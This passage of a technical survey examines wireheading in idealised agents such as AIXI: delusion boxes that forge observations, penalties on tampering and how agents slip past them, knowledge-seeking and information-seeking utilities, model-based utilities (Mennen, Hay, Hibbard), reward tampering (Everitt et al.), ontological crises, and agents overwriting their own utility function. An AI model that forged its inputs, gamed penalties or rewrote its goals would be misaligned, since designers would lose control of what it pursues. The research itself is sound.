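Suppose the goal is five "bright" reports in a row, and the robot would need twelve steps to get them honestly because it has to dry the wick first. Then $n-l=-7$, so the robot will try the photograph if the probability that it works is above 1/128, which is less than one per cent. The reward agent needed to be fairly sure of the box. If the honest route is as short as the forged one, the threshold is 1 and the argument does not show that the robot would cheat.

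Ring and Orseau's argument relies on the discount, but a more general one doesn't. Suppose the agent is certain that the box works, its life ends at step $m$, and its lifetime utility $U$ depends only on observations. For every policy $\pi$,

$$\max_{o_t\ldots o_m}U(o_1\ldots o_{t-1}\,o_t\ldots o_m)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\big[U(o_1\ldots o_m)\mid o_1\ldots o_{t-1}\big],$$

because an average can't exceed the maximum. The left side is what the agent gets by having the box output the best possible continuation. An honest policy can equal it only by producing a top-scoring sequence with certainty. It makes no difference how far back $U$ depends on the observations or how intricate the pattern is.

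Long memory does stop the box from changing observations already on record. But if $U$ is 1 only when the camera has never reported "dark", neither the box nor honest work can restore the score after one such report, so the agent still has no reason to prefer honest work.

A photograph gives an unnaturally steady image, so a designer might give a high score only if the brightness flickers as a flame does. This would rule out the photograph but not the screen, which can show a flickering flame. How much protection such patterns provide depends on the devices within the robot's reach. The worst case is Ring and Orseau's box, which can output anything. They defend it by arguing that any real-world agent will probably have a great deal of control over its immediate surroundings, including its own input.

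The more elaborate goal makes self-deception worse in one respect, because the goal-seeking agent must replace the observations themselves and so blinds itself to the world. The reward agent only has to overwrite the reward in each observation and can let the rest through. Ring and Orseau compare this to human drug use, except that the agent can still reason and receive information.

The prediction-seeking agent does the same. A good predictor makes roughly $-\log_2\rho(q)$ errors before it has learned an environment $q$, because each error eliminates at least half of the remaining probability. Suppose all environments with a box have a combined prior probability of 1/16, and the true one has $2^{-100}$. The agent makes about four errors before it learns that there is a box, and about a hundred before it learns the world behind it. Once it believes in the box, it can program the box to give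 a constant output, which it can predict perfectly.

### Penalising the act of tampering

The general argument assumed that $U$ depends only on observations. A utility that also depends on actions can penalise tampering, as the rule against hanging the photograph did. In Ring and Orseau's model, the designer could easily do this by assigning 0 to every history in which $d_t$ ever differs from the program that passes observations through unchanged.

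It is easy only because the model labels one part of each action as the program for the box. A robot's actions are motor commands, and "raise the left arm" may lift a photograph to the lens or clear a cobweb from it, depending on what the hand is holding, which the history may not show. The robot could also ask a visitor to hang the photograph, and then the forbidden act would never appear among its actions.

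Mennen objects that an agent would exploit any flaw in the rule against tampering, so the rule would have to be perfect, and defining utility over actions and observations doesn't provide a way to write one. If there are a hundred ways to fool the camera and the designer penalises ninety-nine, an agent that maximises utility will use the hundredth, whereas one that picked its tricks at random would succeed only one time in a hundred. Ring and Orseau give the example of a robot that is rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, and soon learns to turn in circles. If its designer penalised circles, a figure of eight would work just as well.

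The penalty does not have to be quite perfect, though, because a trick that escapes it may be slow or unreliable. If the robot scores nothing while it sets up a trick, the delay can deter it, just as a long enough window deterred it from hanging the photograph. Penalising the quick tricks would then be enough. But a more patient robot would accept a longer delay, and a more capable one would need less time, so the penalty is least reliable for the agents that theories such as AIXI describe.

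A broader penalty leaves fewer gaps but also forbids useful work. If the robot loses its score for bringing any object near the lens, it can't wipe the lens clean. If it loses its score for any action that makes "bright" more likely, it can't relight the lamp.

### Why false observations teach nothing

Ring and Orseau's fourth agent resists the box without any penalty. Orseau (2011) proposed it in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* as an agent that needs no teacher and aims only to explore its world as well as possible. Its utility is $-\rho(h)$, so it maximises its utility by minimising the total probability of the remaining environments. Each observation that some of them failed to predict eliminates those environments and raises the utility.

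Suppose the robot gives probability 1/2 to worlds without a delusion box and 1/2 to worlds with one. The worlds with a box differ in two unknown yes-or-no facts about the lamp, so there are four versions, each with probability 1/8. The robot programs the box to output "bright" at a moment when the camera would otherwise report "dark". The "bright" report rules out the worlds without a box, so $\rho(h)$ falls from 1 to 1/2. If the robot does this again, $\rho(h)$ stays at 1/2, because the report would be "bright" in every remaining world. If it looks at the lamp instead, two unaltered observations can settle both facts and lower $\rho(h)$ to 1/8, which raises the robot's utility from $-1/2$ to $-1/8$.

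Ring and Orseau claim only that the agent will not *consistently* use the box, since trying it once may be informative. Their argument also concerns an agent that already knows how its environment will respond but still scores itself by the original prior. They expect a learning agent to behave similarly, but don't prove it.

In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau explained that an agent can't add new knowledge to its environment by manipulating it, because it already knows what it would be adding. He thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function that an agent can't satisfy by faking. The qualifier "non-trivial" matters because a utility equal to the number of times the agent has twitched is also immune to false observations, since it ignores observations, but few designers would want it.

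The knowledge-seeking agent also differs from an agent whose goal is to predict everything. The predicting agent could enter a trap in which its observations are the same whatever it does, and its predictions would then always be right. According to Orseau, such a trap has no value for a knowledge-seeking agent. The knowledge-seeking agent also doesn't face the usual conflict between exploring and using what it has learned, because exploring is its goal.

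### Surprise, information and noise

There are several ways to measure knowledge, and they lead to different behaviour. The score $-\rho(h)$ gives the "square" version its name, because its expected value is minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible histories. Aslanides defines versions that score each percept separately. With $\xi(e_t)$ for the probability the agent gave to the percept that arrived, given its history and action, they are

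$$u_{\text{square}}=-\xi(e_t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad u_{\text{Shannon}}=-\log_2\xi(e_t).$$

Both scores are higher for less likely percepts. The Shannon score measures surprise in bits and has no upper limit. A percept with probability 1/1024 scores 10 bits and one with probability 1/2 scores 1 bit, but their square scores differ by less than 0.5. Without discounting, the Shannon scores add up to $-\log_2$ of the probability of the whole sequence of percepts, given the agent's actions.

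If every possible environment is deterministic, a surprising percept always eliminates some of them, so the agent learns from every surprise. Orseau proved that his agent's performance approaches the optimum for a class of discount weights, but as he told Muehlhauser, the agent works only in deterministic environments. In stochastic environments, it may treat noise as information and watch a television showing static forever. He added that one could well consider this self-delusion.

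This problem undermines the Shannon agent's resistance to the delusion box. If the agent can make the box display random observations, it has an endless supply of observations that are each as surprising as possible, so it does best by shutting out the world and watching the noise.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, proposed a version that ignores noise. Its score is the reduction in the entropy of its beliefs, where entropy measures uncertainty in bits. The expected surprise from the next percept is the sum of two parts:

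$$\underbrace{-\sum_e\xi(e)\log_2\xi(e)}_{\text{expected surprise}}=\underbrace{\sum_\nu w_\nu\sum_e\nu(e)\log_2\frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}}_{\text{expected information}}+\underbrace{\sum_\nu w_\nu\Big(-\sum_e\nu(e)\log_2\nu(e)\Big)}_{\text{expected noise}}.$$

The Shannon agent maximises the whole sum, while the new agent maximises only the information term. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the two agents coincide in deterministic environments, where the noise term is zero.

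The robot at first thinks the lamp's wick is equally likely to be sound, with a nine in ten chance of lighting, or damp, with a five in ten chance. Its first attempt to relight the lamp has an expected surprise of 0.88 bits, of which 0.15 are information about the wick and 0.73 are noise. Once the robot is sure that the wick is damp, each further attempt yields one bit of surprise and no information. The Shannon robot would then keep trying to relight the lamp forever, while the information-seeking robot would have no reason to continue.

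Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter show that their agent avoids inescapable traps and learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take. It gains nothing from false observations, constant or random, because every remaining hypothesis predicts them equally well. Aslanides compared the three versions in a simulated maze with a source of noise. The square and Shannon agents kept observing the noise and stopped exploring, while the information-seeking agent explored normally.

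*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) shows that a knowledge-seeking agent may also fail to seek knowledge if the probabilities of its next percept add up to less than 1. Suppose the robot has two equally likely hypotheses. Relighting the lamp returns a different percept under each, but returns a percept only one time in ten. Waiting returns the same percept under both, half the time. The expected Shannon score of relighting is $-2\times0.05\log_2 0.05\approx0.43$, and that of waiting is $-0.5\log_2 0.5=0.5$. The robot therefore waits, although waiting can't distinguish the hypotheses.

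### An alarm that may never ring

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (October 2026), Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett examined which of these utilities lead to good exploration if the agent maximises them perfectly. Their main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. In inspection mode, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and then a display goes dark. In play mode, the display stays active and responds to button presses with random colours, according to a rule the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

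They count one policy as exploring at least as well as another if its history is enough to simulate the other's, with the right probabilities in every possible world. An agent that inspected can simulate the history of one that played, since it heard the same alarm and can generate random colours itself. An agent that played can't do the reverse. The alarm may still ring after any finite silence, so in the worst case an agent that skipped inspection can do no better than guess the answer by coin flip.

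Viteri and colleagues prove that with the step-by-step square or Shannon utility, every optimal policy skips inspection, for every discount factor below 1. The first observation yields 2 bits of surprise in either mode, although only inspection reveals anything about the world. The next observation comes from the display and yields 1 bit in play mode and none after inspection. More patience doesn't change the result, because inspection has no later advantage. The display acts as a mild delusion box, producing an endless stream of surprising observations that carry no information about the alarm.

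Two other popular goals for curious agents fail in the same machine. An agent that maximises a bonus for rarely seen observations skips inspection if its life has at least 64 steps. An agent that maximises its long-run average influence over what it will observe also skips inspection.

The information utility leads to inspection for every discount factor below 1, but all policies tie in an endless life without discounting. The prior puts half its probability on "never rings" and spreads the rest over ever longer delays, each half as likely as the one before, which makes 2 bits of uncertainty. An agent that only listens also gains 2 bits in the end, because its remaining doubt shrinks towards zero as the silence continues. Viteri and colleagues prove that better exploration always increases the total information, even without discounting, if there are finitely many possible worlds and each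 has positive probability. This result doesn't cover AIXI, which considers infinitely many environments, though Viteri and colleagues extend the guarantee to some infinite classes.

Even a utility based on changes in belief can fail. Suppose the agent can learn four unknown bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never the fourth. The first option gives 4 bits of information and the second gives 3. But if the agent's score is the sum of the absolute changes in its probabilities, it gets 1.875 for learning all four at once and 3 for learning three separately (1 for each bit), so it prefers to know less. This happens because absolute changes don't cancel when added. Scoring the agent by information gained avoids the problem, because each expected gain is a drop in the remaining uncertainty, and the intermediate values cancel as they do when the changes in Armstrong's forecasts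 are added.

These results concern ideal agents that find the best policy for their utility. They don't show how a learning algorithm would behave before it finds that policy. The machine also contains no device for forging the alarm.

### What the designer gives up

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it alone behaves as designed. But it is designed only to learn, so a designer who wants a lamp kept lit can't express this in the agent's utility. The agent might watch the lamp, put it out to see what happens, or take it apart, and once it had learned all it could, it would be indifferent to whether the lamp was lit. Aslanides counts the freedom from "arbitrary" rewards as an advantage of these agents, but it is their main drawback for someone who wants a task done.

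The designer can still choose the class of environments and the prior probabilities. These choices could make the robot more curious about lamps than about anything else, but that curiosity would not be a preference for keeping them lit.

Adding a second term to the utility brings self-deception back. Suppose the robot scores 1 for each "bright", plus the information it gains. With two equally likely hypotheses about the wick, it can expect to gain at most 1 bit of information over its lifetime. If relighting works half the time, the photograph adds an expected half point at every step, so the robot will learn what it can about the wick and then hang the photograph.

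Combining reward-seeking with information-seeking can even make tampering more certain. Aslanides describes the agent BayesExp, which maximises reward but switches to seeking information for a while whenever it expects to learn enough. Under suitable conditions, its performance approaches the optimum in every environment it considers possible, whereas AIXI's may not. In a world with a delusion box, a reward-maximiser does best by using the box. Ring and Orseau's argument was in doubt because their agent might not explore enough to find the box, but BayesExp does explore enough.

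Hibbard objects that the knowledge-seeking agent's utility and discount weights are too specialised, since designers will want agents with many different goals. He looks for a way to let designers choose the goal by scoring the state of the world that the agent infers from its history, instead of scoring the observations themselves.

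## Scoring the inferred world instead of the observations

A robot that scores 1 for every "bright" report prefers the photograph to the lamp. Scoring 1 whenever the lamp is lit would remove this preference, but the robot can't check the lamp directly. It has to infer the lamp's state from its history, and the designs in this section make that inference part of the utility function.

### A utility function over programs

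AIXI already has hypotheses about what lies behind the camera. Each program $q$ in its formula produces percepts, and as it runs it goes through internal states that the agent never perceives. Mennen (2012) observed that the program and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens, and proposed a utility function $U(q,a_{1:m})$ over pairs of the two. In AIXI's formula, the total reward $[r_k+\cdots+r_m]$ stands in front of the sum over programs. All the programs in that sum produce the same percepts, and therefore the same rewards, so moving the bracket inside the sum changes nothing. Mennen then replaces it with the new function:

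$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\sum_{q:\,T(q,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}U(q,a_{1:m})\,2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

This lets a designer assign value to things the agent cannot observe. In a later comment, Mennen gave the example of an agent that cares whether the machine running the world prints zeros on a part of its tape that the agent can't see. He claimed that this formula carries no danger of wireheading, since $U$ only has to compute everything that happens and how desirable it is.

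For infinite lifetimes, he adds a condition much like Wyeth and Hutter's continuity. A designer who rejects this condition can have the agent choose, at its first step, a policy whose value is within some tiny $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable, and follow that policy forever.

### Averaging over the programs that fit

The agent still has only its history to go on, so it can't tell which of the remaining programs is the true one. In the comments under Mennen's post, he and Heinisch worked out what this implies. Any utility function over programs is equivalent to a history utility, namely the average

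$$\bar U(h)=\frac{\sum_{q\text{ fits }h}2^{-\ell(q)}\,U(q,a_{1:m})}{\sum_{q\text{ fits }h}2^{-\ell(q)}}.$$

Heinisch's version of AIXI multiplies the utility of each history by the total weight of the programs that fit it. When the utility is $\bar U(h)$, this total cancels the denominator above and leaves Mennen's inner sum, so the two agents choose the same actions.

Suppose that two programs fit the robot's history. In one, which is 10 bits long, the lamp is lit, and this is worth 1. In the other, which is 12 bits long, somebody has put a photograph in front of the camera and the lamp is out, which is worth 0. The weights $2^{-10}$ and $2^{-12}$ are in the ratio 4 to 1, or 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling, so

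$$\bar U(h)=0.8\times1+0.2\times0=0.8.$$

The history is worth 0.8 whichever program is true. If the world with the photograph had the shorter program, the same history would be worth 0.2.

The conversion also works in reverse. Given any history utility, let $U(q,a_{1:m})$ be the utility of the history that $q$ produces in response to those actions. Scoring worlds therefore produces no behaviour that scoring histories could not. It does help the designer, who can write "the lamp is lit" and let the agent's beliefs determine how much each history is worth.

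The sum in Mennen's formula and the average also differ in computability. If a program can approximate $U(q,a_{1:m})$ from below, then the sum can also be approximated from below. But the average divides by a total weight, so its estimates may fall as well as rise, as they do when the agent updates on evidence. Heinisch tentatively preferred Mennen's version for this reason.

### Hay's version

Hay (2005), in *Optimal Agents*, had described a more general design seven years earlier. The designer chooses an "effect", which can be anything in the world that matters, such as the temperature of a room over time or the state of the universe for the next $T$ years. Writing $z$ for the effect, the value of a complete history is

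$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid h]=\sum_z U(z)\,P(z\mid h).$$

Mennen's function is the case where $z$ is the pair of program and actions. Mennen later noted in his post that Hay had a similar formulation. If the world has a hidden state, the agent uses Bayes' rule to compute $P(z\mid h)$ from the probability of each sequence of states given the agent's actions and the probability that the sequence would produce the agent's percepts.

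One of Hay's examples uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. Some patterns of cells, called gliders, travel across the grid. The agent sees one region of the grid and controls another, and its utility is the number of gliders on the whole grid. It therefore has a reason to launch gliders that will leave its field of view.

Reward is also a special case, in which the effect is the sequence of rewards. That sequence is already part of the history, so the agent has nothing to infer. A thermostat with a perfect thermometer is almost as simple, because the agent can take each reading to be the temperature. But if the designer builds in that assumption and it is false, the agent is back to scoring observations, and it can raise its score by holding the thermometer over a candle instead of heating the room.

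Hay also identified a weakness of the whole family. The agent can test its predictions of the next percept at every step and learn from its errors, but it generally can't test $P(z\mid h)$ this way because it has no direct access to $z$. If the robot's beliefs about the lamp are wrong in a way that never affects the camera, nothing will correct them.

### Why forged reports earn nothing

In the earlier example, the robot's first attempt to relight the lamp has failed, and its next will succeed with probability 0.57. Suppose the robot now scores 1 if the lamp is lit at the end of the next step, and it knows that a photograph only blocks the view. Relighting is then worth 0.57, and the photograph is worth 0 because the lamp stays out. The designer doesn't have to forbid photographs, because the robot's knowledge of how they work makes this one worthless.

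The same holds for any forged percept, provided the agent uses the same probabilities for planning and for scoring. Suppose the robot makes its second attempt and has not yet checked the result. If it looks, it will be certain that the lamp is lit with probability 0.57 and certain that it is out with probability 0.43. Its average belief is still 0.57. If it covers the camera with the photograph, the report is "bright" but its belief stays at 0.57. In general,

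$$\sum_e P(e\mid ha)\,P(\text{lit}\mid hae)=P(\text{lit}\mid ha).$$

The agent can raise the average on the right only by changing the lamp, not by choosing what it perceives. The argument that a delusion box can always supply a top-scoring sequence fails here, because the value of a sequence also depends on the actions that produced it.

Looking is useful only if the robot can act on what it sees. This matters for the best-known design in the family, whose author defends it by showing that the agent has an incentive to keep its view clear.

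### Hibbard's two steps

The agent that Hibbard proposes first chooses a model and then scores the model's hidden state. Its hypotheses are programs that may contain chance, and it keeps only the most probable one,

$$\hat q=\arg\max_q P(h\mid q)\,2^{-|q|},$$

where $|q|$ is the program's length. For example, a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 at every step gives the percepts 1, 0, 1 a probability of $0.8\times0.2\times0.8=0.128$. The agent then averages over the hidden states $z$ that the model may have passed through:

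$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,\hat q)\,u_{\hat q}(h,z).$$

The agent first follows a different utility function that only motivates it to learn a good model. It switches to this one at a set step, or once its predictions are accurate enough.

Keeping a single model simplifies the calculation but discards some of the agent's uncertainty. With the two programs from the earlier example, the agent would keep the 10-bit one and give the history a score of 1, not 0.8. If it still used both programs to plan, it would prefer not to find out which was true, because a decisive test would lower its expected score to 0.8. Hibbard's formulas also use the chosen model for prediction, which removes this reason to avoid the test. But the agent then sees no benefit in running the test, because it expects the result to confirm its model. Hibbard's suggestion that the agent keep mixing the two functions, so that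 it never stops learning, would help.

### A hidden variable and a box

Hibbard's first example is a world with three true-or-false variables, which change at each step by the rules

$$s_t=\begin{cases}r_{t-1}\text{ xor }v_{t-1}&\text{with probability }0.99\\ \text{the opposite}&\text{with probability }0.01\end{cases}\qquad r_t=s_{t-1},\qquad v_t=r_{t-1}.$$

"Xor" is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The agent observes $s$ and $v$ but never $r$. One part of its action, $a_t$, is a guess that scores 1 whenever $a_t=r_t$. Another part, $b_t$, replaces both observations with values the agent chooses, so it works as a delusion box. The agent's actions do not affect $s$, $v$ or $r$ themselves.

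Without noise, and unless all three variables are false, the world repeats every seven steps (1 stands for true):

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s$, observed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $v$, observed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $r$, hidden | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The agent must infer all this from the two observed rows. The pair 1, 0 comes before 0, 0 at step 1 and before 1, 1 at step 4, so the current pair doesn't determine the next one. If the agent overwrites its observations for a few steps and then stops, the sequence usually resumes where it would have been without the interruption. Something other than the observations must therefore track the position in the sequence, which takes at least three variables. A computer search through 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values found only the true rules, in two equivalent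 forms. Hibbard argues, without proving it, that the agent will very probably learn these rules if the training period is long enough. It could fail if, for example, the noise happened to match the agent's guesses, making it look as if the guesses influence $s$.

Once the agent has the right model and a clear view, it knows $r$ for certain, because $r$ is the value of $s$ that it observed one step earlier. If it overwrites its observations, it must predict $s$ from old data instead, and each flip it fails to see may make the prediction wrong. Two flips cancel, so the guess is right if the number of flips is even. After $k$ independent possible flips, each with probability 0.01, the chance of this is

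$$\frac{1+0.98^{k}}{2},$$

which is 0.99 for $k=1$, 0.91 for $k=10$ and 0.68 for $k=50$. Not every flip reaches the value that the agent has to guess. Four in every seven do, so it takes 17 blind steps for ten possible flips to accumulate and 87 for fifty. In the long run the agent is right only half the time.

The forged observations add nothing to the score, because it compares $a_t$ with $r_t$, not with the agent's observations. Hibbard concludes that the agent will not use the box. The deterrent is weak at first, though. A single blind step loses the agent 0.01 of a point, so a small side benefit, such as saving sensor power, could outweigh it.

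The second example has a more tempting box. A variable $s$ keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new random value, and the agent scores 1 if its guess at one step equals $s$ at the next. If it observes $s$ clearly, it is always right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it blinds itself, it averages 0.5. An agent that compared its guesses with the observation instead of with $s$ could use the box to make every observation match its last guess and score 1 at every step, so it would use the box that the first agent avoids.

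### When the agent can afford to be blind

Hibbard's general explanation for these results is that the agent must improve its estimates of the hidden state to maximise its utility. This holds in both examples because they reward correct guesses, but it doesn't hold for every goal about the world. Suppose the robot scores 1 when the lamp is lit, and relighting the lamp never lowers its score. It will relight the lamp at every step whatever the camera shows, so it loses nothing by leaving the photograph over the lens. If relighting a burning lamp put it out, the robot would need to see whether the lamp was lit, and leaving the photograph there would lower its expected score.

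A related limit, which Hibbard acknowledges, is that further observation has no value to an agent that has learned an accurate model of a deterministic world, because the agent can calculate everything that will happen. Without the noise in his first example, a blind agent would keep guessing correctly forever.

This kind of blindness is not self-deception, since the agent gains nothing by it and would still do its task. But once the agent stops looking, it can't discover that its model was wrong or that somebody has since moved the lamp. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, concedes that the approach requires an accurate model, and adds that an agent without one will fail seriously in much simpler ways than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

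The evidence for the design consists of two small example worlds. Hibbard says he offers them as examples, not as a proof that some broad class of agents avoids self-delusion. The rule about average beliefs is more general, but it shows only that forging observations doesn't in itself benefit the agent, not that the agent will keep observing or that its model is right.

### Tampering with what a reward function reads

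In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) look for more general guarantees. They consider agents with a reward function that converts information about the world into a number, and ask when such an agent would have an incentive to corrupt that information. In one hypothetical case, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

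The main example is a grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds. The agent sees only four squares at a time, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest observation of a goal area. Visiting a special square adds a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. To earn the most reward, the agent fills all four squares of its view with fake diamonds and walks to the goal area. This makes it harder for the agent to find its way, because it navigates by the same observations. If the reward function used a separate camera, the agent could fool that camera and keep its own view clear.

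Everitt and colleagues first consider reward functions that take the whole history as input. They show that if some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, at least one such function avoids the problem. In the grid, this function gives reward only if the agent steps up, then right, and then stops. Leike and colleagues use the same construction, which Everitt and colleagues accept has little practical use.

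The alternative, which takes up Hibbard's idea, is to define the reward function on the agent's belief state instead of its observations. A belief state is a summary an agent may keep of everything in its history that matters for predicting its observations. It might be a list of probabilities for the hidden states, or the internal values of a neural network. A belief state can't hold more information than the history it summarises, so a function of the whole history could always assign the same rewards. The belief state is shorter, and it contains everything the agent uses to plan.

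If the agent keeps learning, its predictive model changes, and the same internal values may then stand for different things. An agent that foresees this may try to preserve its current model, because its later choices would otherwise in effect serve a different goal. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent has no incentive to influence its later models if it plans as though its current model would guide all its future actions. This result requires that the reward function stays fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

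They derive these results from diagrams whose arrows represent causal influence. If no path of arrows leads from the agent's action through its later model to its reward, the agent can't gain by changing that model. If there is such a path, the agent might have an incentive to change it. The results therefore cover every agent and world that a diagram describes, which makes them much more general than Hibbard's two examples.

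Even with a fixed model, the reward function must interpret the beliefs correctly for the agent to do the task. Otherwise, the agent may steer itself into belief states that the function misinterprets. The beliefs must also contain the relevant facts. A model that learns only to predict observations need not represent anything that never affects them. The grid meets this requirement because the agent can remove all the fake diamonds by adding a fifth. To predict what it will see afterwards, its model has to track where the real diamonds are.

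### Recognising the lamp

Each of these designs requires a way to tell from a program, a hidden state or a belief whether the lamp is lit. When Heinisch first replaced AIXI's rewards with a utility function, she called recognising and describing the patterns we value "the really hard question". In the comments under Mennen's post, she objected that scoring programs solves wireheading only if the designer can specify which programs contain delusion boxes, which is the same problem.

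Heinisch's own later proof illustrates the objection. *Save the princess* shows that an agent with a well-specified utility function doesn't build a delusion box, but it assumes that the designers identified every environment in which a given action builds one and scored them accordingly. The title refers to an example in which designers want a damsel rescued and write down a score for every history, and the agent finds that the easiest way to get a high score is to save the princess in a Super Mario game.

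Mennen replied that this sounded fairly straightforward for AIXI, because some programs will imitate another program's communication with the agent while something different happens in the background, and AIXI considers both. This is right about the agent's beliefs. In the example with two programs, the photograph gets its weight of 0.2 without the designer's help. But somebody still has to write the function that assigns 1 to the first program and 0 to the second, and that function must also assign a value to every other program that could be the world. The lamp may be a single digit in one program's memory and many simulated particles in another, while a third program may store only a table of future camera images and contain no lamp.

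A commenter on *Save the princess* adds that the true world may not be among AIXI's programs. If the world is at least as complex as the agent, the agent works with approximations, and its evidence favours those that predict its percepts well. These may not accurately represent whatever the utility function measures. The table of camera images might predict every report correctly and still be useless for deciding whether the lamp is lit.

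In Hibbard's proposal, the designer writes specifications, and the agent matches them to structures in its learned model. A specification might refer to a company's debts, the concentration of a pollutant, or the health of a person named John Smith. A specification of a person might include a name and address, a physical description, and pictures. Hibbard assumes that a matching algorithm exists and doesn't discuss how it works. If nothing in the model matches, or if several things do, the agent may fail or keep learning to look for a better match.

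This can't work for a designer who knows nothing about the environment, but Hibbard argues that rewards are no better, because assuming that a reward accurately reflects what the agent should do already assumes a good deal about the environment. That is a fair reply, although the two assumptions are different. A person who gives rewards has to recognise a lit lamp each time, whereas a designer who writes a specification has to say how to identify one in a model that nobody has seen yet.

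Specifying a lamp with pictures is risky because a photograph of a lit lamp would match them too. The robot would then model both the lamp and the photograph accurately but value the photograph. To exclude this, the specification would have to include a behavior that lamps have and photographs lack, such as using up oil.

Hibbard's first example avoids this problem because its specification is "the environment variable that the agent does not observe", and the model has only one. But observations alone can't determine what that variable means. A model that stores the opposite of $r$, and reverses it again wherever the other rules use it, predicts the same observations. An agent that adopted this model would guess wrong at every step and give itself a perfect score. Only the preference for shorter programs excludes the reversed model, since the extra reversals make its rules longer. That preference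 is enough in a world with three variables, but a learned model of a house might encode the lamp in many ways of similar length.

### Goals whose concepts disappear

A match may also fail after it has worked for years. Suppose an agent learned classical physics and is meant to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designer defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum mechanics, its new model may contain nothing that corresponds exactly to an atom. De Blanc (2011) gives this example in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, where an ontology is the agent's model of its environment and a crisis occurs when a new model leaves the old goal undefined.

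The agent could avoid such crises by defining its goal in terms of percepts, as AIXI does, because percepts stay the same whatever model it uses. De Blanc rejects this solution because designers care about the agent's effects on the world, and any reward signal is only a proxy for those effects. Mennen's agent avoids a crisis because its utility function already covers every program it could come to believe in, but its designer would have had to decide beforehand what "temperature" means in each one.

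de Blanc proposes translating the goal instead. Suppose both models have finitely many states, and let $\varphi(s'\mid s)$ be the probability with which state $s$ of the new model corresponds to state $s'$ of the old one. The new utility is the average

$$U_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_{s'}\varphi(s'\mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(s').$$

The translation should depend only on how the models behave, not on the names of their states. To find it, a computer searches for two mappings, one in each direction, that let each model stand in for the other. Translating a state from the new model into the old one, predicting the effect of an action there, and translating the result back should give nearly the same answer as predicting the effect directly in the new model. The two models should also predict nearly the same percepts.

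In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can step left or right, it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best of ten searches matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and matched the middle cell to each of the two old inner cells with probability about one half. The right end therefore keeps a utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as one would hope.

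This case is easy because the agent can see when it is at the right end, so a reward based on the latest percept would still have worked after the change, without any translation. If the goal had been the third cell of the four, which looks just like the second, the same mapping would give the fourth cell of the new corridor a utility of 1 and the middle cell about one half. That seems reasonable, but it is less clear that the designer meant this.

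The photograph causes a more serious problem. Suppose the robot's old model has two states, "lit", in which the camera always reports "bright", and "out", in which it always reports "dark". The new model adds a state in which the lamp is out but a photograph covers the lens, so the camera reports "bright". The translated model has to predict that report, but the old state "out" always predicts "dark". The method must therefore map the new state at least partly to "lit", and the robot earns at least part of the score by using the photograph. A translation that preserves predictions also preserves the old model's failure to distinguish the lamp's state from the camera's report of it.

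de Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and it assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same. He suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes. He also suggests that a designer might assign utilities to only some states of a single model and leave the agent to extend them to the rest.

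## Keeping the function in force when the agent can change it

Even a utility function that recognises a lit lamp perfectly guides the robot only while it stays in force, and a capable robot may find a way to overwrite it. Let $u_t$ be the step utility in force at step $t$, and suppose the robot maximises

$$\sum_{t}\gamma^{t-1}u_t(h_{1:t}).$$

The robot can then replace its function with one that returns 1 whatever happens, and get the top score forever, even with the lamp out. The number $r_t=u_t(h_{1:t})$ has become a reward again, because a mechanism in the world produces it and the robot can take over that mechanism, which is now inside the robot instead of being Bob's button.

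Heinisch imagines a screen that displays the agent's utility function, which may change at each step. The agent can see the screen, so its history determines which function is in force at every step, and the sum above is therefore one fixed function of the history. That sum can satisfy the window clause, because the displayed functions may depend on the whole past. But the robot still gets the top score by changing the display.

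Everitt and colleagues mention that in some versions of Super Mario, certain sequences of moves let a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, which a capable agent could use to set its own score. They also imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write an update for itself.

### Four ways to score the future

An agent that expects its utility function to change must decide which version to use when scoring its plans. Heinisch compares three rules, and a commenter under her post adds a fourth. The table omits discounting and assumes that the agent is planning at step $k$ and its life ends at step $m$.

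| Agent | What it adds up | What it expects its later choices to maximise |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | $\sum_{t=k}^{m}u_k(h_{1:t})$: every step by today's function | Today's function |
| Running-score | $\sum_{t=k}^{m}u_t(h_{1:t})$: each step by the function then in force | The same running score |
| Hindsight | $\sum_{t=k}^{m}u_m(h_{1:t})$: every step by the final function | The final function |
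| Foresighted | $\sum_{t=k}^{m}u_k(h_{1:t})$: every step by today's function | The function then in force |

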